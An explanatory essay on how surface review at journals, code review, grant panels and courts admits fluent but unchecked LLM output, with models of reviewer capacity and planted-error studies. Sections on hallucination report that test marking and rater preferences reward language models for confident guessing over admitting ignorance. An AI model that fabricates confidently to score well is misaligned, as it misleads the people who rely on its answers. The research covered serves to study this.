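# How weak acceptance standards let plausible but unchecked AI output through

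## What does an acceptance standard test, and how can it favour plausible errors?

An acceptance standard is what a submission must show, and what a reviewer must check, before someone accepts it. A person or panel applies this standard at a gate, the point where they decide whether to let through a scientific paper, software change, grant proposal or court filing. Reviewers have limited time, so they test some claims, take others on trust, and judge the rest by signs of quality that are quick to check, such as fluent prose, the expected format and apparent completeness. Judging a submission by these signs is surface review, while careful review means testing its important claims against evidence, for instance by opening a cited source or running the code.

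Large language models (LLMs), such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are AI systems that produce text or code. With LLMs, it takes almost no effort to produce work with the surface signs of quality, whether or not its claims are true. A gate that relies on surface review may therefore admit more errors than before, even if reviewers work just as hard. The size of the increase depends on what reviewers leave untested, which differs a good deal among the four gates.

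### What reviewers read and what they take on trust

In peer review, a researcher submits a manuscript to a journal or conference, and an editor or programme chair decides whether to accept it after hearing from outside experts. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, describes the practical use of this process modestly, as helping editors decide which manuscripts suit their journals. The experts read the manuscript but have much less to do with the work record, meaning the code, data, logs and intermediate results behind it. Editors at ecology journals, according to *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing* (2018), chose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject and not for skill with data or code. In machine learning, the code is often missing altogether. Hicsonmez, Samet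 and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted public code for papers accepted at five leading conferences and found that the share with code fell at all five in 2025. Missing code matters because some errors don't show in the prose. A manuscript can read the same whether or not the team trained its model on the data meant for testing it.

Reviewers take citations on trust too. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more, mostly from AI and human–computer interaction. The interviewees tended to presume that a citation was sound until something made them doubt it. One said that if the related work looked reasonable, "I won't spend time checking whether it is reliable". Of the 203 survey respondents, 178 cited lack of time as an obstacle and 128 cited difficulty finding the exact passage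 in the source. Of the 188 who consult reviewer guidelines, 14 had seen detailed instructions on checking citations. Only 3 to 4% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may well care about citations more than most.

In code review, a maintainer reads a developer's pull request, a proposed change to a software project, and merges or refuses it. *What to look for in a code review*, a page of Google's public engineering guide, puts the design of the change first, then whether it does what the developer intended. Reviewers mostly expect the developer to have tested the change before review. The standard for approval is deliberately below perfection. Willison (2019) quotes the rule that reviewers should favour a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system. Reviewers also have little time. The 100 respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025)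 reported spending a median of about three hours a week on reviewing.

Unlike prose, software can be tested by running it, but reviewers often don't do this. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) describes a survey of reviewers for BOSC, a conference on open-source software in biology. The review form had an optional field for whether the submitted software ran at all. Reviewers were less likely to check this themselves than any other criterion, and ten did not assess it.

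A grant panel faces a harder problem, because the work it judges does not exist yet. Applicants submit a plan, usually with a budget and an account of their earlier research. Experts score or rank the proposals, and the funder decides, often on the experts' advice. The panel can test claims about past results if it has the time and the data. It cannot run the proposed study, so it must partly trust the applicants' account of what is feasible, and the writing is much of the evidence it has.

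In court, a lawyer, or a party without one, files a paper with a clerk, and a judge later rules on it. The first step is designed to let nearly every paper through. Under the US federal rules, in the University of Iowa's edition *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), a clerk must not refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. Hamilton County Courts' *Rule XIX Accuracy and Procedure* (2025) makes the filer solely responsible for accurate captions and says the clerk has no duty to verify them. The safeguard is the signature. Under federal Rule 11, a signer who presents a paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have or will likely have evidence behind them. A judge may punish a breach, but an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve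 the motion and allow the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. Richmond (2025) points out in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means.

The court gate differs from most of the others because the filer must serve nearly every later pleading and motion on the other parties, who have a strong motive to find faults in it. A busy judge may still trust that the cited cases exist and support the argument. A fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case or paper that does not exist, can get through because of that trust.

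Much of this practice assumes that the submitter has already checked the work. Google's reviewers expect tested code, and a court relies on the signer's inquiry. Similarly, one reviewer interviewed by Fang and colleagues said that checking the literature was primarily the author's responsibility. Unchecked output, meaning machine output that its submitter has not tested against sources, data or execution, looks as if it has been through this first check. If the reviewer then relies on surface signs, nobody has checked it.

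### Plausible, correct and checked

Output is plausible if it looks right to a competent reader who has not checked it. It is checked if it has been tested against something outside the text, such as a source, a dataset or a run of the program. Being plausible, being checked and being correct are separate properties. A correct proof may look wrong to a reader who doesn't know the method, an unchecked pull request may work correctly, and a checked claim may still be false if the check was too weak or tested the wrong thing.

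Plausible errors also spread without AI, as an old medical example shows. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs. More than 1,700 publications have cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. When Leung and colleagues examined the citations in 2017, fewer than a fifth acknowledged that the letter concerned hospital settings only. A reviewer who checked only that the letter existed would have missed the error, because only reading the letter could reveal that it did not support the claim.

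LLMs produce plausible falsehoods because of how they are trained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best open-weight models, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the requested format.

Their explanation has two parts. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a large body of text. Format and spelling follow patterns, so the model learns them well. A stranger's birthday follows none. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by treating the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, according to how probable the model finds them. They prove a lower bound, roughly

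generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate,

less two correction terms. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with dates, and the second is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

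Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences guide training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Those raters are doing surface review themselves, and the model learns to give answers that pass it. This explains why fluency is poor evidence of truth in machine text, but it doesn't establish an error rate for any particular system. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors.

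### Why polish once carried information

Fluency was better evidence of sound content when people did the writing. Writing well took time and some command of the subject, and people who took care over the prose were somewhat more likely to have taken care over the substance. Economists call this costly signalling. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) traces the idea to Michael Spence's 1973 work: an observable action can separate good candidates from weak ones if its net benefit is smaller for the weak ones, for example because they find it harder.

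Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how writing complexity relates to quality, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and flagged probable LLM assistance from word patterns in the abstracts. For the comparison with quality, they used only preprints posted from 2023 onward and treated later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough mark of merit. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without signs of LLM help, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

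The study does not establish cause, and it predates current models. Its detection of LLM use is imperfect, and complexity is only one part of polish. It also measured merit by the verdicts of the review process itself, so it cannot show how many flawed papers got through. Nor does it show that reviewers are easily fooled. They gave the elaborate LLM-assisted papers lower marks, so something other than the prose must have influenced them. The finding supports the narrower claim that elaborate writing had stopped being a sign of good work in these manuscripts.

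Effort is easier to measure in job applications, because an online platform can record how long each one took. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before LLMs, written proposals that took more time scored higher as signals. With the platform's AI writing tool, more effort went with a lower score, while the average score was higher at every level of effort. The stakes per application were small (before LLMs, the average took 1.47 minutes), and hiring differs from peer review. But the same mechanism applies, because a reader can infer little about who did the work from polish that everyone can have.

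### Two rates and an invented example

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of flawed submissions, or of individual errors, that it catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The detection rate also depends on whether it counts submissions or errors. Someone who finds one of five errors in a paper has caught a flawed submission but only 20% of its errors. Measuring detection requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers run planted-error experiments, in which they insert known errors and count how many of them reviewers find.

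Neither rate gives the proportion of accepted work that is flawed, because that also depends on the mix of submissions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reviewers receive 1,000 submissions, of which 800 are sound and 200 are flawed. They accept 40% of the sound submissions, 30% of the polished but flawed ones, and 5% of the clumsy, flawed ones. At first, only 20 of the flawed submissions are polished.

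| Situation | Flawed submissions | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Flawed share of accepted work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish takes effort: 20 flawed submissions have it | 200 | 320 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Polish is free: all flawed submissions have it | 200 | 320 | 60 | 15.8% |
| Polish is free and flawed submissions double | 400 | 320 | 120 | 27.3% |
| As above, plus a check that stops 80% of flawed work | 400 | 320 | 24 | 7.0% |

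The reviewers are equally careful in the first three rows, where they apply the same acceptance rates and accept even polished errors less often than sound work. Yet the flawed share of what they accept rises sixfold. If rejecting an error counts as detecting it, their detection rate falls from 92.5% in the first row to 70% in the second, solely because clumsiness no longer reveals the errors. The rate stays at 70% in the third row, but the flawed share still rises because the reviewers receive more errors.

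The last row shows the effect of adding a test of substance after the reviewers' decision, assuming no false alarms. If the test had a false alarm rate of 10%, it would also reject 32 sound submissions, leaving 24 flawed ones among 312 accepted, or 7.7%. This may benefit a journal but harm the 32 authors whose sound work is rejected.

Real reviewers would eventually change their habits. Once they noticed that polish no longer indicated quality, they might discount it or check more. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they could instead fall back on other easy signs, the author's reputation and institution. Authors can also respond to these changes, so formal models of both sides are useful.

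### What would count against the thesis

The argument holds only if flawed work is reasonably common among AI-assisted submissions. If AI output is right more often than the human work it replaces, effortless polish may do no harm. Suppose the acceptance rates are those in the example and every submission is polished. A gate that received 950 sound submissions and 50 flawed ones would then accept 380 and 15. The flawed share would be 3.8%, lower than when polish took effort. The break-even point is about 59 flawed submissions in 1,000, down from 200. That requires a large improvement, but AI systems have improved a great deal, and whether they have reached this point in a given field is an empirical question.

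The argument would also fail if reviewers could see quality directly. In Achim's model, making output easier to produce does not reduce verified knowledge when quality is observable. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) similarly finds that when checking keeps pace with the number of claims, signs of quality that are easy to produce no longer decide outcomes.

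Finally, a weak acceptance standard may do little damage if errors are found soon afterwards. An opposing lawyer may look up the cases before the judge rules, or automated tests may break the day after a maintainer merges a bad change. Errors in science seem to take longer to find. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a retraction rate of 0.05% for AI and machine-learning publications, and Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers without their authors' code, which succeeded for 63.5%. The gap between the retraction rate and the failure rate overstates the number of uncorrected errors, since a correct paper can be too vague to reproduce. With help from the original authors, the success rate rose to 85%. Even so, with a retraction rate of 0.05%, retractions probably don't correct most of the errors that peer review misses.

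## Why does cheap production weaken checking?

Real authors and reviewers respond to each other, unlike the reviewers in the invented example, who kept the same habits whatever arrived. If polish earns acceptance, authors spend more time on polish, and if submissions pile up, reviewers check a smaller share of them. Several researchers modelled these responses in 2026. In all their models, checking can weaken when work takes less effort to produce, even if nobody behaves dishonestly. The models differ on how severe the damage is and whether a review process can recover.

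### How much writing has lost as a signal

The models start from the observations that authors produce more with LLMs and that their prose is less informative about their work. Kusumegi and colleagues measured both. To estimate the effect on output, they counted each author as an LLM adopter from the first manuscript whose abstract showed statistical signs of LLM help, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing rapidly anyway. Adopters posted 36.2% more manuscripts on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

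These figures may be too high. An author has to post a paper to count as an adopter, so a productive spell raises both the chance of being counted as one and the measured output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity. On the other hand, current models write much better than those the adopters used, so the effect may be larger now.

The gains were uneven. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43.0% and 89.3% more papers, depending on the repository, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This complicates the idea that polish used to be a sign of quality, because good English partly reflected where someone grew up. A reviewer who relied on it would have undervalued sound work by people writing in a second language. Once polish took little effort,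 reviewers lost some information about authors' care, along with a source of bias.

Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversed link between elaborate writing and publication when they counted syllables per word, participial clauses or promotional language, so it doesn't seem to depend on one readability formula. The style has also spread. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, while sentence structure became simpler. In biomedicine, most papers are now written with LLM assistance, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

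The study of freelance job applications, *Making Talk Cheap*, measures merit by whether the person hired completed the job, which does not depend on reviewers' verdicts. Before LLMs, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job post improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it predicted successful completion. After LLMs spread, it stopped predicting completion, and employers became much less willing to pay for it.

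So the employers noticed, but they had little else to judge freelancers by. Ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to pre-LLM data to simulate a market in which applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

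### More claims than reviewers can check

Publishers that can no longer sort submissions by their prose could check more of them, but only if they have the capacity, and submissions are growing quickly. According to publishers' figures collected by Achim, Elsevier received about 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million, and those to arXiv by 14.3%, to 284,486. For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

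Reviewers have not kept up. In eight years of data from a major submission system, editors more than doubled their invitations to review, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Reviewers were therefore probably agreeing to about as many reviews as before. Their reluctance predates LLMs. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

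You and colleagues express the imbalance as a ratio, which may be called checking pressure:

pressure = claims per period × cost of checking one claim ÷ checking capacity.

The cost depends on how decisive the check is, as well as on how long it takes. If rerunning an experiment takes five hours but settles the question only half the time, the effective cost is ten hours. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 central claims, each with an effective cost of ten hours, and its reviewers have 5,000 hours between them. The pressure is 2. You and colleagues assume that the share of claims that reviewers check is

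q = min(1, 1/pressure),

so these reviewers check half. If claims double and hours stay the same, the pressure is 4 and they check a quarter.

When reviewers check a paper, they give it the score it merits. Otherwise they go by its surface, and the score equals the merit plus an error. The effect of these errors depends on the noise-to-signal ratio r, which is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true merit across the submissions. At r = 1, misleading impressions spread the scores as widely as real differences do. The correlation between score and merit is then

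(1 + (1 − q)² r)^(−1/2).

| Pressure | Share checked, q | Noise-to-signal ratio, r | Correlation, published formula | Correlation if each paper gets a full check or none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The squared correlation is the share of variation in scores that reflects merit. By the published formula, it falls from 80% in the second row to 64% in the third and 31% in the fourth.

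The last column is there because the formula doesn't quite match the assumption behind it. You and colleagues describe reviewers who check a given paper with probability q, but in their algebra every paper gets a partial check, which shrinks each error by the same factor. If reviewers check some papers fully and others not at all, the unchecked ones keep their whole error, and (1 − q)² in the formula becomes (1 − q). The direction of the result is the same, but maintaining a standard requires more checking. To keep the correlation at 0.9 when r is 4, reviewers would have to check 76% of papers by the published formula and 94% by the corrected one.

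The ratio r rises as a field matures and the real differences between papers become small. It may rise further if authors respond to pressure by trying many variants and reporting the best. You and colleagues illustrate this with gains that follow a Pareto distribution, in which most adjustments achieve little and a few appear to achieve a lot. With an exponent of 3, the median best result from 100 attempts is about four times the median result from one attempt. If the gain is a fluke that would disappear in a rerun, the extra attempts have added only noise. LLMs that write and run experiments make such attempts easier.

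### When effort on truth stops paying

So far the authors' work is given, and only its evaluation gets worse. You and colleagues also ask how an author who wants a high score would divide a fixed amount of effort. A share e goes into making claims that would survive careful review, and the rest goes into surface appeal. The author's expected return is

f(e) + (1 − q) g (1 − e).

Here f(e) is the return on sound work, which rises with effort e at a diminishing rate, and g is the return per unit of effort on surface appeal when nobody checks. The author does best to move effort towards sound work until one more unit yields the same return in either use, which happens when f′(e) = (1 − q)g. If surface appeal yields at least as much as the first unit of sound work, (1 − q)g ≥ f′(0), the best choice is to put no effort into soundness.

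Authors can shift effort away from soundness quickly as checking becomes less likely. In an invented example, the return on sound work is f(e) = e − e²/2, and g, the return on surface appeal, is 1.2. An author whose work reviewers always check puts all effort into soundness. That share falls to 40% when q, the chance of a check, is 1/2, to 10% when q is 1/4, and to zero when q is 1/10. LLMs push effort further from soundness by increasing the number of claims, which lowers q, and by making surface appeal easier to produce, which raises g.

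The threshold does not depend on r, so a conference's scores could still follow merit closely when its authors already have no reason to work on soundness. With q and r both at 0.1, the correlation is 0.96, yet the author in the example has stopped working on soundness. You and colleagues conclude that a venue's past reputation is a poor guide to its future. However, the correlation and the author's choice come from separate calculations. If authors stopped working on soundness, the merit of their papers would change, and the correlation would have to be recalculated.

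You et al. go further and call the collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. Whether it is inevitable depends heavily on g. Since 1 − q can never exceed 1, an author will keep putting some effort into soundness, even if nobody checks anything, as long as g is smaller than f′(0). In many fields f′(0) may be large, because without the first hours of honest work there is no result to polish. The model also leaves out curiosity and the fear of later exposure, both of which encourage sound work. You et al. accept that their theory would be wrong or incomplete if a field under high pressure, with noisy signals, kept its scores close to the truth. Strong habits of informal replication might keep them close.

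### How authors and reviewers can reinforce each other

In that model, reviewers check as much as their capacity allows. In practice, they also choose how carefully to work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, let both sides choose. Authors do either acceptance-oriented work, which they design to please reviewers, or exploratory work, which has a less certain reception. Reviewers do either surface review or careful review. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of evaluations that are surface reviews. Two equations describe what each side gains by taking the easier course:

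author's gain from acceptance-oriented work = α + βy

reviewer's gain from surface review = γ + κx.

An author's gain from acceptance-oriented work combines the saving in production cost with the difference in the chance of acceptance. The term α is this gain when all review is careful, and β measures how much it grows as surface review spreads. A reviewer's gain from surface review is the time saved, minus any personal value they place on getting the decision right. The term κ is positive if acceptance-oriented authors add to the workload, for instance by submitting more papers. Authors and reviewers gradually move to whichever practice benefits them more.

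Two stable states exist if α and γ are negative while α + β and γ + κ are positive. In the first, nearly all review is careful and nearly all authors explore, while in the second, nearly everyone has taken the easier course. Neither authors nor reviewers gain by switching individually in either state. Everyone in the second state might prefer the first, but no one can reach it alone. An author who returned to exploratory work would meet surface reviewers who undervalue it, and a reviewer who returned to careful review would face a heavy workload for little reward.

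Liu and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Producing an acceptance-oriented paper takes 0.1 off that, and producing an exploratory one takes off 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, while surface reviewers reverse those rates. If y is the share of reviews that are surface reviews, an author gains −0.1 + 0.4y by switching to acceptance-oriented work, which is positive once y passes a quarter. If x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, a reviewer gains −0.2 + 0.4x by switching to surface reviewing, which is positive once x passes a half. Because acceptance-oriented papers take less to produce, authors begin to switch while most reviews are still careful.

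Both states accept 65% of submissions, so nobody could tell from acceptance figures which state a conference was in. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented one has a value of 0.6, the value accepted per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the other. This 40% loss comes entirely from the assumed 0.6. If acceptance-oriented papers had a value of 1.2, nobody would behave differently, but the second state would yield 0.78, more than the careful state's 0.65. The equations show why a state persists, but judging whether it is harmful would require independent evidence about the papers.

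Making papers easier to produce can also destroy the careful state. When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as many papers as exploratory authors, acceptance-oriented work had the higher payoff even if every review was careful. In their example, careful review gives acceptance-oriented authors an average payoff of 0.35 per submission and exploratory authors 0.45, so an output advantage of about 29% is enough. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated output gains that are mostly larger than this, but for LLM users in general. If exploratory authors speed up by the same proportion, exploratory work still has the higher payoff under careful review.

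A gate can escape the bad state by auditing enough submissions. Suppose it pays for careful review of a fixed share of submissions, chosen independently of what the volunteer reviewers do, and lets that review decide the outcome. Once this share exceeds 75%, acceptance-oriented work is no longer worthwhile for authors, even if all the volunteers use surface review. Authors then switch away from it, the workload falls, and the volunteers return to careful review. With less auditing, a gate already deep in the bad state stays there. A reward for careful review also removes the bad state if it exceeds 0.2, a fifth of what an acceptance is worth to an author.

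The audits or rewards can end once enough people have changed for the recovery to last. When the model started with 80% of both groups taking the easier course, a reward of 0.3 led to a lasting recovery if it continued for 43 units of model time, but the gate weakened again if the reward ended sooner. These units do not correspond to months or years.

### Why the best possible editor may still lose ground

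Achim gives the editor every advantage except knowing how good each project is, so that poor management can't explain these failures. Researchers know the quality of their own projects and choose how extensive and ambitious to make their submissions, which is called scope. The editor sees scope without effort and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine submissions of each scope. From all possible rules, the editor picks the one that produces the most verified knowledge (the scientific contribution that review is expected to establish) from the hours reviewers supply.

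Scope helps to sort researchers because broad projects are relatively less attractive to weaker ones. The editor can promise deeper review to broad submissions, and weaker researchers will leave that option alone if

extra value of the deeper review ≤ extra cost of the broader submission.

Suppose a weaker researcher values the deeper review at 3, and broadening the paper takes effort equal to 5 on the same scale. The researcher won't bother. If an LLM cuts that effort to 2, it becomes worthwhile to imitate stronger researchers by broadening the paper.

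The editor can respond by demanding still more scope, but reviewers then have more to read. Achim proves that maintaining a fixed difference in treatment between strong and weak submissions eventually takes more reviewing time than any finite budget can supply. The editor can also make imitation less rewarding by giving strong submissions less review and weak submissions more, but this takes hours away from the submissions where review establishes the most. The editor may end up treating both groups alike.

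Once production is cheap enough, even the best rule cannot avoid the loss. The best rule when production is very cheap deters imitation even though imitation costs little. The editor could have used the same rule somewhat earlier, when imitation cost more, and it would have taken the same hours and verified the same knowledge. The best rule at that earlier date therefore did at least as well. Before production becomes cheap enough for this argument to apply, lower costs can also increase verified knowledge, because they allow more worthwhile projects to go ahead.

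The loss disappears if the editor can observe quality directly, because imitating good projects then gains nothing, and easier production only makes more good projects worth carrying out. The damage in this model comes from hidden quality and occurs even with a fixed number of researchers, whereas the pressure in You and colleagues' model comes from volume. A cap on submissions would relieve that pressure but would not restore what scope used to reveal about quality. A fee that rises with scope could discourage imitation, as the effort of production once did.

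Reviewers then make the loss worse by volunteering fewer hours, because they decide how much time to give based on how much an average hour contributes to science, and each hour now achieves less. Suppose that 10% more reviewing time would yield about 5% more verified knowledge, and that the burden on reviewers grows with the square of their hours. The cut in hours then makes the original loss a third larger.

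Achim concludes that verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, though the fall can level off once the editor treats all researchers alike. Society may still be better off because research takes fewer resources to produce. In Achim's model, every researcher, even the weakest, wants deeper review because review establishes the value of the work. But an author who suspects that a paper is wrong would presumably prefer a quick look. Deeper review of broad submissions would itself deter such authors, making the editor's problem easier than Achim describes.

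### Marking schemes and guessing by the models

The same kind of selection affects the LLMs that people use to write submissions, because the usual way of marking tests favours guessing over answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows the effect of deducting a point for each wrong answer.

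| Per 100 questions | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | 24 | −51 |

Under the usual marking, o4-mini scores slightly higher despite making almost three times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of a full point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the marking of the main tests, because a few extra tests of truthfulness cannot outweigh many that reward guessing. Partial credit does not automatically solve the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes WildBench, which marks real conversations on a ten-point scale but can still score "I don't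 know" below a fair answer containing small fabrications.

Marking also matters during training, when developers adjust a model to earn more reward for its answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only correctness often makes models worse at judging their own certainty and more likely to give wrong answers to other kinds of problem. The paper's remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to subtract the Brier score from its reward. This score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, a model that states 10% confidence receives an average reward of 0.01, while one that states 90% receives an average of −0.63. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

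The two models in the table differ widely in how often they guess. Of the questions it didn't get right, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 33% wrongly and left the rest unanswered, while o4-mini answered 99% wrongly.

The rate covers only questions that the model cannot answer, so a low rate does not guarantee few errors. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest makes 6 errors in 100 questions. One that knows half the answers and guesses wrongly on 12% of the rest also makes 6, though it leaves far more questions unanswered. Still, the gap between two models of similar accuracy suggests that a model can guess much less without giving many fewer right answers. The gap also means that the number of fabricated facts reaching a gate depends partly on which model the submitters use.

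### Which links have data behind them

The models of peer review use chosen parameters, and none estimates how much flawed work a real journal accepts. The best-supported claim is that LLMs increase output and make prose less informative, although most of the evidence is observational. Submissions have clearly grown, though the causes are not well documented. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, had 7,243 submissions in 2024. Liu and colleagues cite organisers' figures of 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, when 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. The boom in AI research contributed to that increase, and LLMs may have as well.

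There is much less evidence on what reviewers do with the extra work. You et al. give no estimate of q or r for an actual venue, but they explain how to obtain them. An organiser could record how long checks take and how often they change a decision. To estimate r, the organiser could rerun a sample of experiments under standard conditions. The spread of the rerun results would indicate how much the papers truly differ, and the spread of the gaps between reported and rerun results would indicate the noise.

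Liu and colleagues also say that they have not measured β or κ. Measuring β would require comparing how careful and surface reviewers treat the two kinds of work, and measuring κ would require varying reviewers' workloads and recording what they check. Many reviewers told Fang and colleagues that they lacked time to check citations, which makes a positive κ plausible but does not show how large it is.

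The example's assumption that careful reviewers prefer exploratory work is less well supported. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) in which human evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel grant proposals. If careful reviewers accepted both kinds of paper equally often, acceptance-oriented work would always yield a higher net return in the example, because it takes fewer resources, and no amount of auditing would bring exploration back.

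Achim's account of why reviewers volunteer has some support. In a 2007 survey by Tite and Schroter, people gave a paper's expected contribution to its field as one of their main reasons for agreeing to review. But reviewers had begun turning down more invitations long before LLMs, so their reluctance now doesn't by itself confirm that cheaper production is driving them away.

The pessimistic results also depend on the assumption that checking does not get easier as writing does. If AI doubles the number of claims but halves the work of checking each one, the total work of checking stays the same. Achim likewise finds that better verification tools increase both verified knowledge and the time that reviewers offer. The outcome probably depends on the field. A computer can quickly check a formal proof or rerun a short program, while repeating a materials experiment may take months of work and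 special equipment. AI-written reviews reduce the work left for reviewers only if they test the claims, since a tool that imitates reviewers' scores adds no checks.

Finally, You et al. assume that a checked paper gets exactly the score it deserves. If reviewers miss errors even when they look for them, the correlation is below 1 before pressure builds up, and extra reviewing hours help less than the formula implies.

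## How many errors do human peer reviewers catch?

In experiments at two medical journals, reviewers found about a third of the major errors that researchers had planted in test papers. The model by You and colleagues, in which a checked paper gets exactly the score it deserves, therefore overstates how well human checking works. Reviewers also let through fabricated citations, which a simple search can often expose. The share they catch is less certain, because most audits cover only accepted papers.

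### Errors that researchers planted

The best-known experiment took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. They sent every reviewer the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review.

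Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, which they received before any training, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. They most often found biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study.

Training helped only slightly. The trained groups found more major errors than the control group soon afterwards, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary of the trial on a website run by ASAPbio, which promotes openness in peer review. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting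 checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented trial of a migraine treatment containing ten major errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of these, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Even so, of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance.

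So reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors and still reject it. But they have ten chances to become suspicious of a paper with ten major errors. If a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten is less than 2%, while the chance of missing a single serious error is 67%. A real submission with one hidden flaw is therefore much more likely to get past a reviewer than these test papers were.

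Using several reviewers helps if they notice different things. At the same one-in-three rate, at least one of three independent reviewers would catch a given error 70% of the time. The gain is smaller if some errors are hard for everyone to see. For example, if every reviewer finds the same three errors out of nine, more reviewers would catch nothing extra.

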